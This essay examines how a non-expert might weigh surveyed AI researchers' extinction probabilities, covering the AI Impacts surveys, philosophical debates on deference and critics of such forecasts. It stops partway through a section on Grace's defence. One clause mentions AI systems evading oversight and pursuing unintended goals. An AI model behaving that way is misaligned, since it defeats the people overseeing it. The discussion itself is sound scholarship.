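# How to use AI researchers' surveyed extinction probabilities when forming one's own credence

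## The three surveys and their extinction questions

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has led a series of surveys since 2016 on what machine-learning researchers expect from AI. Among other things, the surveys asked for the probability that advanced AI will turn out as badly for humanity as extinction would. Results are available for 2016, 2022 and 2023, and the median answer to the main question was 5% each time.

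People disagree about whether a non-expert should adopt the researchers' 5% as their own credence. The argument for doing so is that most people cannot assess the technical arguments about AI themselves, and non-experts usually do well to believe roughly what experts believe on technical matters. Much of the disagreement depends on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 100%. The median of a set of credences is the middle one when they are ordered from lowest to highest, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. The two can be very different. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.2%. If the most worried person had answered 11% instead of 60%, the mean would drop to 5.4% and the median would stay at 5%. The survey answers also include many low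 numbers and a tail of high ones, so it matters a good deal which average a writer quotes.

### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The survey took about 12 minutes and came with a financial reward. The invitation email did not mention the topic of the questions, so that people with strong views would have less reason to opt in.

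The 2022 survey was close to a rerun. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team took everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and split them at random between this survey and another group's. It then emailed everyone in its half whose address it could find, about 4,271 people, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

For 2023 the team widened the pool to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team had 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 bounced or failed, and received 2,778 responses from the remaining 18,459, or 15%. In a small pilot beforehand, the team offered payment to one random group and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered everyone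 $50.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* first presented the 2023 results as a preprint (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the final version under the same title in October 2025, with the authors in a different order and fuller coverage of the 2022 survey (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). The final version adds that 95% of the 2023 respondents finished the survey, against 73% in 2022, which matters when comparing the two years.

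To check whether the wider pool had changed the results, the survey team compared the full 2023 sample with the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences from the earlier surveys. This subgroup's opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The detailed comparison in the appendix covers when respondents expected AI to reach various milestones, so it bears only indirectly on the extinction answers.

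In all three years, roughly four in five or more of the invited researchers did not take part. The results may therefore have non-response bias, the distortion that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not.

### The wording

The main question depends on a concept the surveys share, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In 2022 and 2023, respondents were also told to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". So HLMI could exist while most people still had jobs. The bar is still high. Grace and colleagues point out that an earlier survey required only a machine able to do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

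In the overall-impact question, respondents assume that "HLMI will at some point exist" and divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity "in the long run". The outcomes range from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with milder versions of both and a neutral outcome in between. The well-known 5% is the median share that respondents gave to the "extremely bad" outcome.

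Because respondents take HLMI for granted, this 5% is a conditional probability, the chance of disaster *if* HLMI comes. To get from there to the chance of disaster through HLMI outright, one multiplies by the chance that HLMI ever comes:

P(HLMI and an extremely bad outcome) = P(HLMI) × P(extremely bad outcome, given HLMI)

A reader who accepts the 5% and is 80% confident that HLMI will exist some day should therefore multiply the two to get 4%. The adjustment is large only for readers who doubt that machines will ever do everything people do.

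The words "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" are vague, since extinction is only an example, so in 2022 the team added questions that describe the outcome more precisely. The general extinction question is about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe ..." of the species. The loss-of-control question is about the same outcome, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. In 2023 the team added a 100-year question, which is the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end.

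None of the three extinction questions is conditional on HLMI existing, so each answer already includes the respondent's doubt about whether AI will get that far and does not need to be multiplied by the probability of HLMI. Only the 100-year question has a time limit. The loss-of-control question is narrower than the general one because it arguably excludes a catastrophe that the general question would include, in which people deliberately use obedient AI systems to destroy or enslave the rest of humanity.

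Even the more precise questions cover both extinction and permanent and severe disempowerment, because the team wanted to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. Calling the resulting figures "extinction probabilities" is therefore convenient but slightly misleading. Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, considers this a real limitation, since the answers don't show how much of the probability is for everyone dying and how much is for similar outcomes. Some respondents mentioned other dangers in their written comments, and she thinks the share for literal extinction may be low.

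Respondents in 2016 received only the overall-impact question. In 2022 some also received either the general or the loss-of-control question. In 2023 everyone who finished the survey received the overall-impact question first and, at the end, one extinction question that the software picked at random. About half got the general version, and the rest divided almost evenly between the other two. Because the assignment was random, each group is a fair sample of all the respondents, so a gap between the answers to two versions comes from the wording or from chance.

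### The answers

The table shows the results for all the questions. The counts, medians and means for the extinction questions come from Grace and colleagues' preprint, and the 2016 mean comes from AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey. The 2016 paper gives no count of respondents for the overall-impact question. A dash marks a figure missing from these publications.

| Question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
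|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction, general | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | – |
| Extinction, general | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction, loss of control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | – |
| Extinction, loss of control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
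| Extinction, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The overall-impact median did not change between 2016 and 2023, but the mean rose from 9% to 14% between 2016 and 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome also fell between 2022 and 2023, from 48% to 38%. These drops may not mean that researchers became less worried, because the two extinction questions asked in both years show no similar drop. Their means shifted in opposite directions by about a percentage point or less, which is well within what chance would produce in groups of 149 and 162 people.

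The last column of the table shows the share of respondents who gave 10% or more on the extinction questions, following the abstract and chart in Grace and colleagues' paper. In one passage, Grace and colleagues instead describe these shares as people who gave "greater than 10%". The difference matters because 10% is a round number that many people write down.

The median answer stayed at 5%, but individual answers varied widely. In 2022, a quarter of those who answered the overall-impact question gave an extremely bad outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%. The median fell among the remaining 27% or so, whose answers were in between. Answers were a little less divided in 2023, when 58% gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and 10% gave at least 25%.

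In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. On average they gave 52% to the two good outcomes together, 21% to the neutral one and 27% to the two bad ones. The median for "extremely good" was 10%, down from 20% in 2016 but still twice the median for "extremely bad". The five medians do not together make a forecast, because each is the middle answer to a separate item and the set need not match any respondent's view. For the same reason, they added up to only 75% in 2023, whereas the means add up to 100%.

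The median extinction probabilities are 5% for the general and 100-year versions of the question and 10% for the loss-of-control version. It is odd that the last is higher, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, and this is one of several signs that the wording affects the answers. The AI Impacts FAQ argues from the 100-year version that if the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of extinction within a century, the chance over the whole future must be at least as large. That follows if respondents answer consistently, but the loss-of-control result casts some doubt on whether they do.

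In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked much the same question of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and got a lower figure. Of the 2,652 researchers they invited, 524 took part, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%. AI Impacts treats much of their data as not directly comparable because they had changed the definition of HLMI and the wording of many other items. Even so, the unbroken run of 5% figures comes from a single family of surveys.

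### The claim that half of AI researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction

The median answer to the 2022 survey's loss-of-control question was 10%, so at least half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. Only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents (about 22%) answered it, so half is about 81 people. Their probabilities were for extinction *or* permanent and severe disempowerment, not extinction alone. This result is often misreported as half of all AI researchers seeing at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction.

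The small sample matters less than it might seem, because the 162 were drawn at random from the respondents, and a share near one half in a sample that size is accurate to within about eight percentage points 95% of the time. The 661 people who were asked the same question in 2023 also gave a median of 10%, and 51% of them answered 10% or more. The popular version's mistake is its choice of question. The 149 people who answered the general extinction question in 2022 gave a median of 5%, so fewer than half of them can have answered 10% or more, even though their question covered a broader event. People who quote the 10% as the view of AI researchers are using the highest of the available results and leaving out the words that made the question specific.

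The claim is not far off. In 2022, 48% of the 559 respondents to the overall-impact question gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome for which the question gives extinction as an example. For 2023, it would be fair to say that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. These figures describe the people who answered, not all AI researchers.

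In 2023, 97% of respondents answered the overall-impact question and 95% answered some version of the extinction question. Some critics have nonetheless concluded that hardly anyone answered the extinction questions. The AI Impacts FAQ traces this mistake to the random assignment of respondents to one of three versions. A reader who sees that only 655 of 2,778 respondents answered the 100-year version may assume that the rest skipped the question, when most of them answered another version.

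### The missing 2024 survey

Grace's team ran the survey again in 2024, but the results appear to be still unpublished as of December 2026. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked on a web forum, in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, for something newer than the 2023 figures, and Grace replied two days later that the 2024 results should be out soon. The AI Impacts FAQ listed them as "coming soon" in October 2025 and still did in June 2026. Other researchers have continued to use the 2023 data. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) used the general extinction question from 2023, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as the expert benchmark for a poll of an audience at Harvard.

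The latest published answers to the extinction questions date from October 2023, the year GPT-4 came out. There are more recent surveys of researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports one in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The table does not include this result because a policy preference can't be converted into a probability.

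## The case for taking the researchers' answer as one's own

Most people who hear about the researchers' 5% already have a view, even if only a feeling that the idea is far-fetched. Epistemic modesty is the view that one's credence should follow the balance of informed opinion, with little extra weight for one's own judgment. Someone who accepts this would mostly set their initial feeling aside and adopt a credence close to the researchers'.

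Gregory Lewis argues for a strong version of this view in his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), which is about belief in general, not AI. He thinks one should give one's own conviction no more weight than that of any "epistemic peer", meaning someone about as likely to be right on the question, and should give more weight to people who are more likely to be right.

### Lewis's arguments

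Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They have discussed everything they can see about one tree, and Adam is still 80% confident that it is an oak, while Beatrice is at 40%. A third person, Oliver, can't see the tree but knows both estimates and that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so his best estimate is 60%. Over thousands of such trees, he would do better by averaging the two estimates than by always siding with Adam. Lewis argues that Adam should move to 60% too, because he also knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, and the fact that the 80% estimate is his own is not evidence about the tree.

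The average already includes the leaves, which Adam has seen and Oliver hasn't, because they are what brought Adam to 80%. If Adam moves halfway to Oliver's estimate and then edges back up because the leaves look so oak-like, he counts the leaves twice.

Averaging also cancels out individual mistakes. In Lewis's simple model, people's estimates scatter around the right answer, which for a one-off event like extinction is the credence that a perfectly rational and fully informed observer would have. The typical error of the average is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of people. For the 1,321 researchers who answered the general extinction question in 2023, it would be about a thirty-sixth of one researcher's typical error. The model assumes that people err independently and don't all lean the same way, and both assumptions are doubtful for members of one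 profession.

Lewis concedes that simple averaging isn't always right. Suppose two people each see a different one of two tossed coins. Both coins are heads, so each person reports a 50% chance that both are. Anyone who saw tails would have reported 0%, so when they compare answers, each can infer that the other saw heads. Both should then be certain that both coins are heads, but averaging their answers still gives 50%. When people hold different evidence, the best combined answer can lie outside the range of their individual answers.

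Adam and Beatrice are equals, but most people have less expertise in AI than machine-learning researchers do. Lewis compares a non-expert to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock. Someone who can read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial, so the non-expert should simply adopt the expert's answer.

### What philosophers make of disagreement

Before Lewis wrote, Elga (2007) had argued in *Reflection and Disagreement* that people should give their peers' views the same weight as their own. He imagines two friends who start out thinking they are equally good at judging which horse won a race, and who often disagree. If one of them is 70% confident of being right each time they disagree, then after enough races that friend will conclude that the other made most of the mistakes and is the worse judge, without ever having checked a result. Elga finds this absurd, so he concludes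 that neither friend may favour their own side at all. On this view, someone with 99 peers who judged independently should give their own view 1% of the weight.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, also argues for moving towards one's peers' views. In his best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Both should become much less confident. Christensen thinks one must judge the other person's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. In *Disagreement*, an interview with Richard Marshall, he explained why with the example of a pilot who calculates that there is enough fuel to reach a farther airport, then notices that the plane is high enough for thin air to impair thinking. The pilot can't settle the worry by pointing to the calculation, even if it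 is correct. Similarly, someone who puts extinction at 0.1% can't dismiss the researchers just because their own argument for 0.1% seems good.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the view that peers who disagree should give each other's opinions equal weight, because it ignores the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Under equal weight, both settle on 80%, and Kelly doubts that averaging two mistaken credences can make 80% reasonable. He thinks they should count the original evidence as well as each other's opinions.

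Kelly still gives other people's opinions a lot of weight. A mathematician with a valid proof should lose confidence in it if many colleagues independently judge it unsound. As the number of independent peers grows, Kelly thinks their opinions eventually outweigh the original evidence almost completely. He and Elga would therefore give nearly the same advice to someone who disagrees with a thousand independent experts. Their dispute matters mainly when there are few experts or the experts have influenced one another.

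Elga also describes what it means to defer completely. A person who treats a weather forecaster as an expert has a 60% credence in rain on learning that the forecaster's is 60%. In symbols, for any claim H about the weather:

P(H, given that the forecaster's credence in H is x) = x

If the person knows something the forecaster doesn't, such as that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds, they should believe what the forecaster would believe if she knew it too. Readers of the surveys have likewise seen three more years of AI development since the researchers gave their latest published answers. A deferential reader should therefore try to estimate what the researchers would say now, using the 5% only as a starting point.

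### From the researchers' 5% to one's own

The step from "the median researcher says 5%" to "I should believe about 5%" depends on five premises:

1. Machine-learning researchers know more than the non-expert about whether AI will cause extinction or something as bad.
2. The people who answered the survey are typical of those researchers.
3. Their answers express real credences about the outcome that the non-expert wants to know about.
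4. The median is the right single figure to take from all the answers.
5. The non-expert has no important evidence that the researchers lacked, and no good reason to think their own judgment is better.

If all five are true, about 5% is the best estimate the non-expert can make, but each is open to challenge. Using the median makes a large difference by itself, since the mean answer to the general extinction question was more than three times as high.

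Someone who only partly accepts the premises can give the researchers part of the weight. The simplest way is a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the probabilities. If w is the researchers' share of the weight:

all-things-considered credence = w × 5% + (1 − w) × credence by one's own lights

A person's credence by their own lights is based only on their own assessment of the arguments, while their all-things-considered credence also counts other people's opinions as evidence. The table shows the results for a person whose own figure is 0.1% and for one whose own figure is 90%. The last row gives the person's figure the same weight as each of the 1,321 researchers' answers, and uses 5% as the researchers' combined view.

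| Researchers' share of the weight | Own figure 0.1% | Own figure 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.55% | 47.5% |
| Nine tenths | 4.51% | 13.5% |
| 1,321 parts in 1,322 | 5.00% | 5.06% |

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and gives the researchers' answer only half the weight still ends at about 2.5%, a twenty-five-fold rise. Starting lower makes little difference, since someone who starts at one in a billion also ends at about 2.5%. To stay below 1%, the sceptic who starts at 0.1% has to give the researchers less than about 18% of the weight, which is hard to justify for someone who has never studied the subject.

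Anyone who asks sceptics to defer to the researchers should, to be consistent, ask pessimists to do the same. People usually quote the 5% against those who dismiss the risk, but someone whose own estimate is 90% and who gives the researchers' answer nine tenths of the weight has to come down to 13.5%.

Lewis says a person can develop and argue for their own view while believing, all things considered, that the experts are more likely to be right. This is his answer to the objection that if everyone simply deferred, nobody would discover that the experts were wrong. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in macroeconomics but thinks that anyone with the power to set policy should follow the consensus.

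### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who is far more worried than the median researcher, attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). His main complaint is that modest people discard good reasons for their views. A person who has studied a question knows a lot about how they reached their answer, such as which arguments they checked and which common errors they guarded against. Yudkowsky thinks modesty requires them to set this knowledge aside and consider only that they believe their reasoning is good. Every crank believes that too, so the person ends up trusting themselves no more than they would trust a crank.

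Yudkowsky tries to show that this kind of modesty leads to absurd results. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake. If about a third of the moments in which people believe they are awake occur in dreams, then a person who considers only that belief should think there is a one-in-three chance that they are asleep. Nobody should accept this, because a waking person can notice differences between being awake and dreaming. Yudkowsky also asks why modest people don't believe in God, as most of humanity does. If they may use their own judgment about that, he sees no reason why they shouldn't use it elsewhere.

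Lewis answers the charge of discarding reasons as he does in discussing Adam's leaves, by saying that a person's reasons are already in the credence they contribute to the average. This works against an opponent who is truly a peer, but it doesn't settle the matter when the details of someone's reasoning show that they are *better* than a peer, and Yudkowsky wants to keep those details.

Lewis gives the existence of God a credence of about 10%. He discounts the billions of believers because they did not reach their belief independently, and he discounts philosophers of religion because believers are more likely to enter that field. These adjustments are sensible but take a good deal of personal judgment. Lewis admits that working out which experts to trust can start to look like working out the answer oneself.

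Lewis is more persuasive when he asks people who overrule the experts, "How are you better?" Finding a flaw in the experts isn't enough, because the critic may have the same flaw and know less. Lewis has looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and he thinks their bold claims succeed more often than chance but still fail more often than not. Yudkowsky partly agrees, and warns in *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book, that sloppy thinkers will find broken expertise wherever they look for it.

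Yudkowsky's objection still applies to people who have a specific argument that the researchers haven't considered. Lewis advises them to estimate how far the experts would move if they heard the argument, reduce that estimate to allow for the usual overconfidence, and ideally show the experts the argument. Few people who think 5% is too high or too low have such an argument.

The researchers' 5% is hard to dismiss as too silly to count, because no simple check rules out a 5% chance of disaster from AI. Philosophers allow people to ignore some absurd answers. If one friend calculates that each diner owes more than the whole bill, the other can ignore the answer, since a share of the bill can't exceed the total. Defenders of equal weight have had some trouble explaining why their view permits this, and Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, finds both Elga's and Christensen's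 explanations unsatisfactory.

### Modesty about modesty

Another objection is that modesty is self-defeating. The philosopher Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Lewis himself says that only a minority of epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) accept views like his. A modest person should then defer to the majority and give up modesty.

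Lewis calls his defences incomplete. He suggests that some opponents may only mean that a person is entitled to keep their view when others disagree, not that keeping it makes them more accurate. He says many other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves, and he ends by exempting modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant.

Christensen has a better answer, which he gives Marshall using a very weak principle. If someone thinks casually about a claim for a few minutes while high and comes to believe it, then learns that 100 sober and better-informed people have independently studied the claim and all reject it, they should not keep believing it. Almost everyone would accept this principle, yet it could undermine itself if 100 such people rejected it. So a principle can undermine itself in some circumstances and still be true. Christensen grants that the disagreement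 among philosophers is a reason to be less confident in his own view, and admits he is probably a little more confident in the view than it allows.

The objection gives people a reason not to be certain of modesty, but it does not refute it. Someone torn equally between deferring completely and trusting their own 0.1% could reasonably average the two results, which again gives 2.55%. The objection is also weaker against deferring to experts than against giving peers equal weight. Many philosophers think a person may keep their view when an equal disagrees, but few would say the same about a beginner who disagrees with people who have studied the subject for years. Even Kelly says that a student whose teacher is better at assessing the arguments will be right more often by simply believing the teacher.

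### Working out who the experts are

When Lewis posted his essay online, one commenter pointed out that it conflates two claims: that people should give their peers' views equal weight, and that they have peers and can identify them. The first has no practical consequences without the second. The commenter used AI risk as an example. Having heard weak arguments from AI researchers, the commenter proposed to stop counting them as peers on that subject.

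Lewis replied that a person in this position should lose confidence in their own reasons instead. If people may treat anyone who disagrees with them as less of an expert, then a crank who has "refuted" a theorem can conclude that mathematicians are fools. He saw no problem in moving towards the views of researchers who were more sceptical about AI risk than the commenter, although he said it was tricky to judge how expert they were on the subject.

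He is right about demoting people merely because they disagree, but it is still hard to identify the experts. In an example from Lewis's essay, someone who asked explosives experts in the early 1940s whether far more powerful explosives were coming would probably have heard no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The question seemed to be about explosives, but answering it required knowledge of physics. Whether AI will cause human extinction depends partly on how AI systems work, which the surveyed researchers know well. It also depends on how governments and companies will behave, and on whether people could regain control of a system that went wrong. The case for deferring to the researchers therefore depends on whether they can forecast these things well too.

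Elga, however, thinks people rarely count their opponents on controversial subjects as peers, because the two sides also disagree about many related questions. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann believes Beth is wrong about most of these, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. A person who thinks the researchers are wrong about how soon human-level AI will arrive, and about whether machines can have goals, could discount their 5% in the same way. Someone with only a vague sense that 5% is too high couldn't, because they have no such set of disagreements to point to.

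### Double counting

Averaging works best when each person contributes their own independent opinion. Lewis illustrates the problem by adding a third person, Charlie, who on his own judgment is 40% confident that the tree is an oak. The right average of the three is (80 + 40 + 40) / 3, or about 53%. But suppose Beatrice has already moved to 60% to take account of Adam's opinion, and reports that figure. Charlie then averages 80, 60 and 40 and gets 60%, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times and Beatrice's original opinion only half a time.

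The same thing may have happened in the surveys. The extinction questions ask for a probability without saying whether respondents should rely only on their own reasoning or also take other people's opinions into account. A researcher who has never thought hard about extinction might give a figure borrowed from a colleague, a famous scientist or the published results of the previous survey. If many did so, the results count a few people's opinions hundreds of times. Kelly, who writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", gives the example of philosophers trained at Oxford and Harvard, who took opposite sides on a famous question largely according to where they had studied. A student who believes something because a teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's own belief.

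A standard statistical formula shows roughly how much this could matter. If n people's errors have a correlation of r with one another, their average is about as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,321 respondents are equivalent to about 10 independent people. The true correlation is unknown, and it also reflects other things respondents share, such as their training and what they read.

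Lewis's remedy is for people to report their credence by their own lights and keep their all-things-considered credence for private use. That would help in a future survey, but it can't separate the two in answers researchers have already given. A reader's own estimate can have the same problem. If someone first heard of the risk through the 5% figure, and their "own" estimate is partly a reaction to it, averaging that estimate with the 5% counts the researchers twice.

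Double counting reduces how much the researchers' answers should move people who have views of their own. It doesn't show that 5% is too high or too low, since the borrowed opinions may be good ones. Suppose the researchers count as only 10 independent peers, and a person averages their own credence with those 10, giving each equal weight. Someone who starts at 0.1% then ends at about 4.6%, close to the researchers' figure, while someone who starts at 90% ends at about 12.7%, more than twice that figure.

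## The case against reading a probability off the surveys

Deferring to machine-learning researchers makes sense only if they know something about the chance of extinction that other people don't. Several critics of the surveys think the researchers have no such knowledge, because nobody can give a well-founded probability of human extinction from AI. In their view, a thousand answers to the question are therefore no more informative than one.

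### Complaints about the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He gave his reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought people could therefore use almost any answers to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents were doing "a careful risk analysis", and said that getting useful answers would require funding research on each risk and benefit.

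The complaint that the survey assumes HLMI applies only to the overall-impact question, not to the three extinction questions, whose medians were no lower. Dietterich's doubt that respondents analysed the risk carefully is harder to answer. The whole survey takes about a quarter of an hour, which leaves a minute or so per question, too little time for anyone to analyse the risk of extinction. At best, respondents were reporting conclusions they had reached earlier.

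Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one of the surveys and later regretted it. He objected that the questions don't specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. Asking for a total across all causes is legitimate, and insurers estimate such a total when they work out the chance that a customer will die before 80. But insurers have death records to work from, while respondents would have had to think of the possible routes to extinction and add up their probabilities, which probably few did.

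### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. Statisticians call such a set of events a reference class. People have proposed several reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

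Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

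A forecaster with no data or theory to show can only appeal to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill may not carry over to a very different question. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, that record would not be a good reason to believe the claim.

They also think track records can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters predict different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, but rounds anything below 1% up to 1%. The first is better, but showing this with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion using another, the Brier score. So many are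 needed because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the penalty for rounding it up is tiny.

These numbers are so large because very unlikely events make up a small share of the questions. A test that used only unlikely events would need far fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of 60 independent events, and none of them happens. If the 5% figures were right, the chance of that would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the forecaster's estimates are probably too high. The main obstacle is finding 60 events similar enough to extinction from AI for the result to apply to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends mainly on the lack of a reference class.

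Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Forecasters on scored platforms also have a reason to guess too high, since the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. This incentive can't have affected the surveys, because nobody scored the respondents. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate the risk. They find these less persuasive and set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Someone only trying to decide what to believe has to consider errors in both directions.

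Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about public policy, and part of their argument rests on the political principle that governments shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to forecasting in principle, and say it may help companies and other private decision makers. But they call surveys that only report researchers' aggregate numbers "misinformative", and their reasons for thinking the numbers baseless apply to private readers as much as to governments. They have kept to this position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". In a May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argued that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based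 on demonstrated ones.

### Shendruk and the pooling of guesses

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The post helped set off a public panic, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes. In response, Amanda Shendruk, who writes the newsletter *Not-Ship*, called such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026). The odds of dying in a plane crash come from more than a century of safety data, but there are no data for AI extinction, and a famous expert's reputation takes the place of a method. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher whose own estimate is 10–20%, more or less agrees. He says in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just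 making a wild guess".

Shendruk also rejects the idea that combining many experts' guesses makes them more reliable, since it just turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Averaging cancels out individual mistakes, as in Lewis's model, but not errors that all the researchers share. In 2023, the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The survey therefore estimates the average opinion of people like the respondents to within about 1.2 points, but it doesn't show how far that average is from the right figure.

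Averaging would also preserve any knowledge the researchers share, even if each answer contained only a little. Shendruk is right that pooling can't create knowledge, but her conclusion that the pooled number is baseless follows only if the researchers know nothing relevant.

### No feedback on extinction

Dietterich, Narayanan and Kapoor, and Shendruk have different complaints, but the same argument underlies most of what they say:

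1. A non-expert should defer to researchers about extinction only if the researchers have expertise in judging it.
2. People become expert at judging something by making judgments and finding out whether they were right.
3. Nobody has ever found out whether a judgment about human extinction from AI was right.

If all three premises are true, nobody has the required expertise, and non-experts have no reason to defer.

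*Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, supports something close to the second premise. Kahneman was known for studying experts' mistakes and Klein for studying their successes, but they agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only where events follow regular patterns and there is enough opportunity to learn them. Experienced nurses and fire commanders can meet both conditions, but people who make long-term political forecasts don't. A person can also be an expert at one task and not at another. An AI researcher quickly finds out whether a new training method works, but gets no practice in judging whether governments could regain control of a dangerous system. Kahneman and Klein also concluded that how confident people feel is no guide to whether their intuitions are reliable.

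The second premise, however, is too strong. The Manhattan Project physicists in Lewis's example had never seen an atomic explosion, but they had a well-tested theory. The premise should therefore allow a well-tested theory to substitute for feedback. The amended premise still applies to the researchers' 5%, because there is no comparable theory of how advanced AI would behave or how society would respond.

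Kahneman and Klein were also writing about intuitions, whereas people can check an explicit argument step by step. Some steps in the arguments about extinction concern things researchers can observe, such as whether current AI systems evade oversight. A researcher may therefore know more about the danger than a non-expert without knowing enough to choose between 1% and 10%. Consistent with this, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found more disagreement about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) and other dangers with no historical record than about dangers such as cybercrime.

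The third premise is true, and it counts equally against experts who say the risk is tiny. The AI researcher Yann LeCun told Axios that any guess is a wild one, but he also guessed that doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

### Grace's defence of the guesses

Grace concedes much of this in the AI Impacts FAQ. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and says people should treat them as rough estimates. She thinks it would often be better to respond with urgent and more dedicated analysis than to act on the exact numbers. She gives two reasons why the guesses are still worth having.

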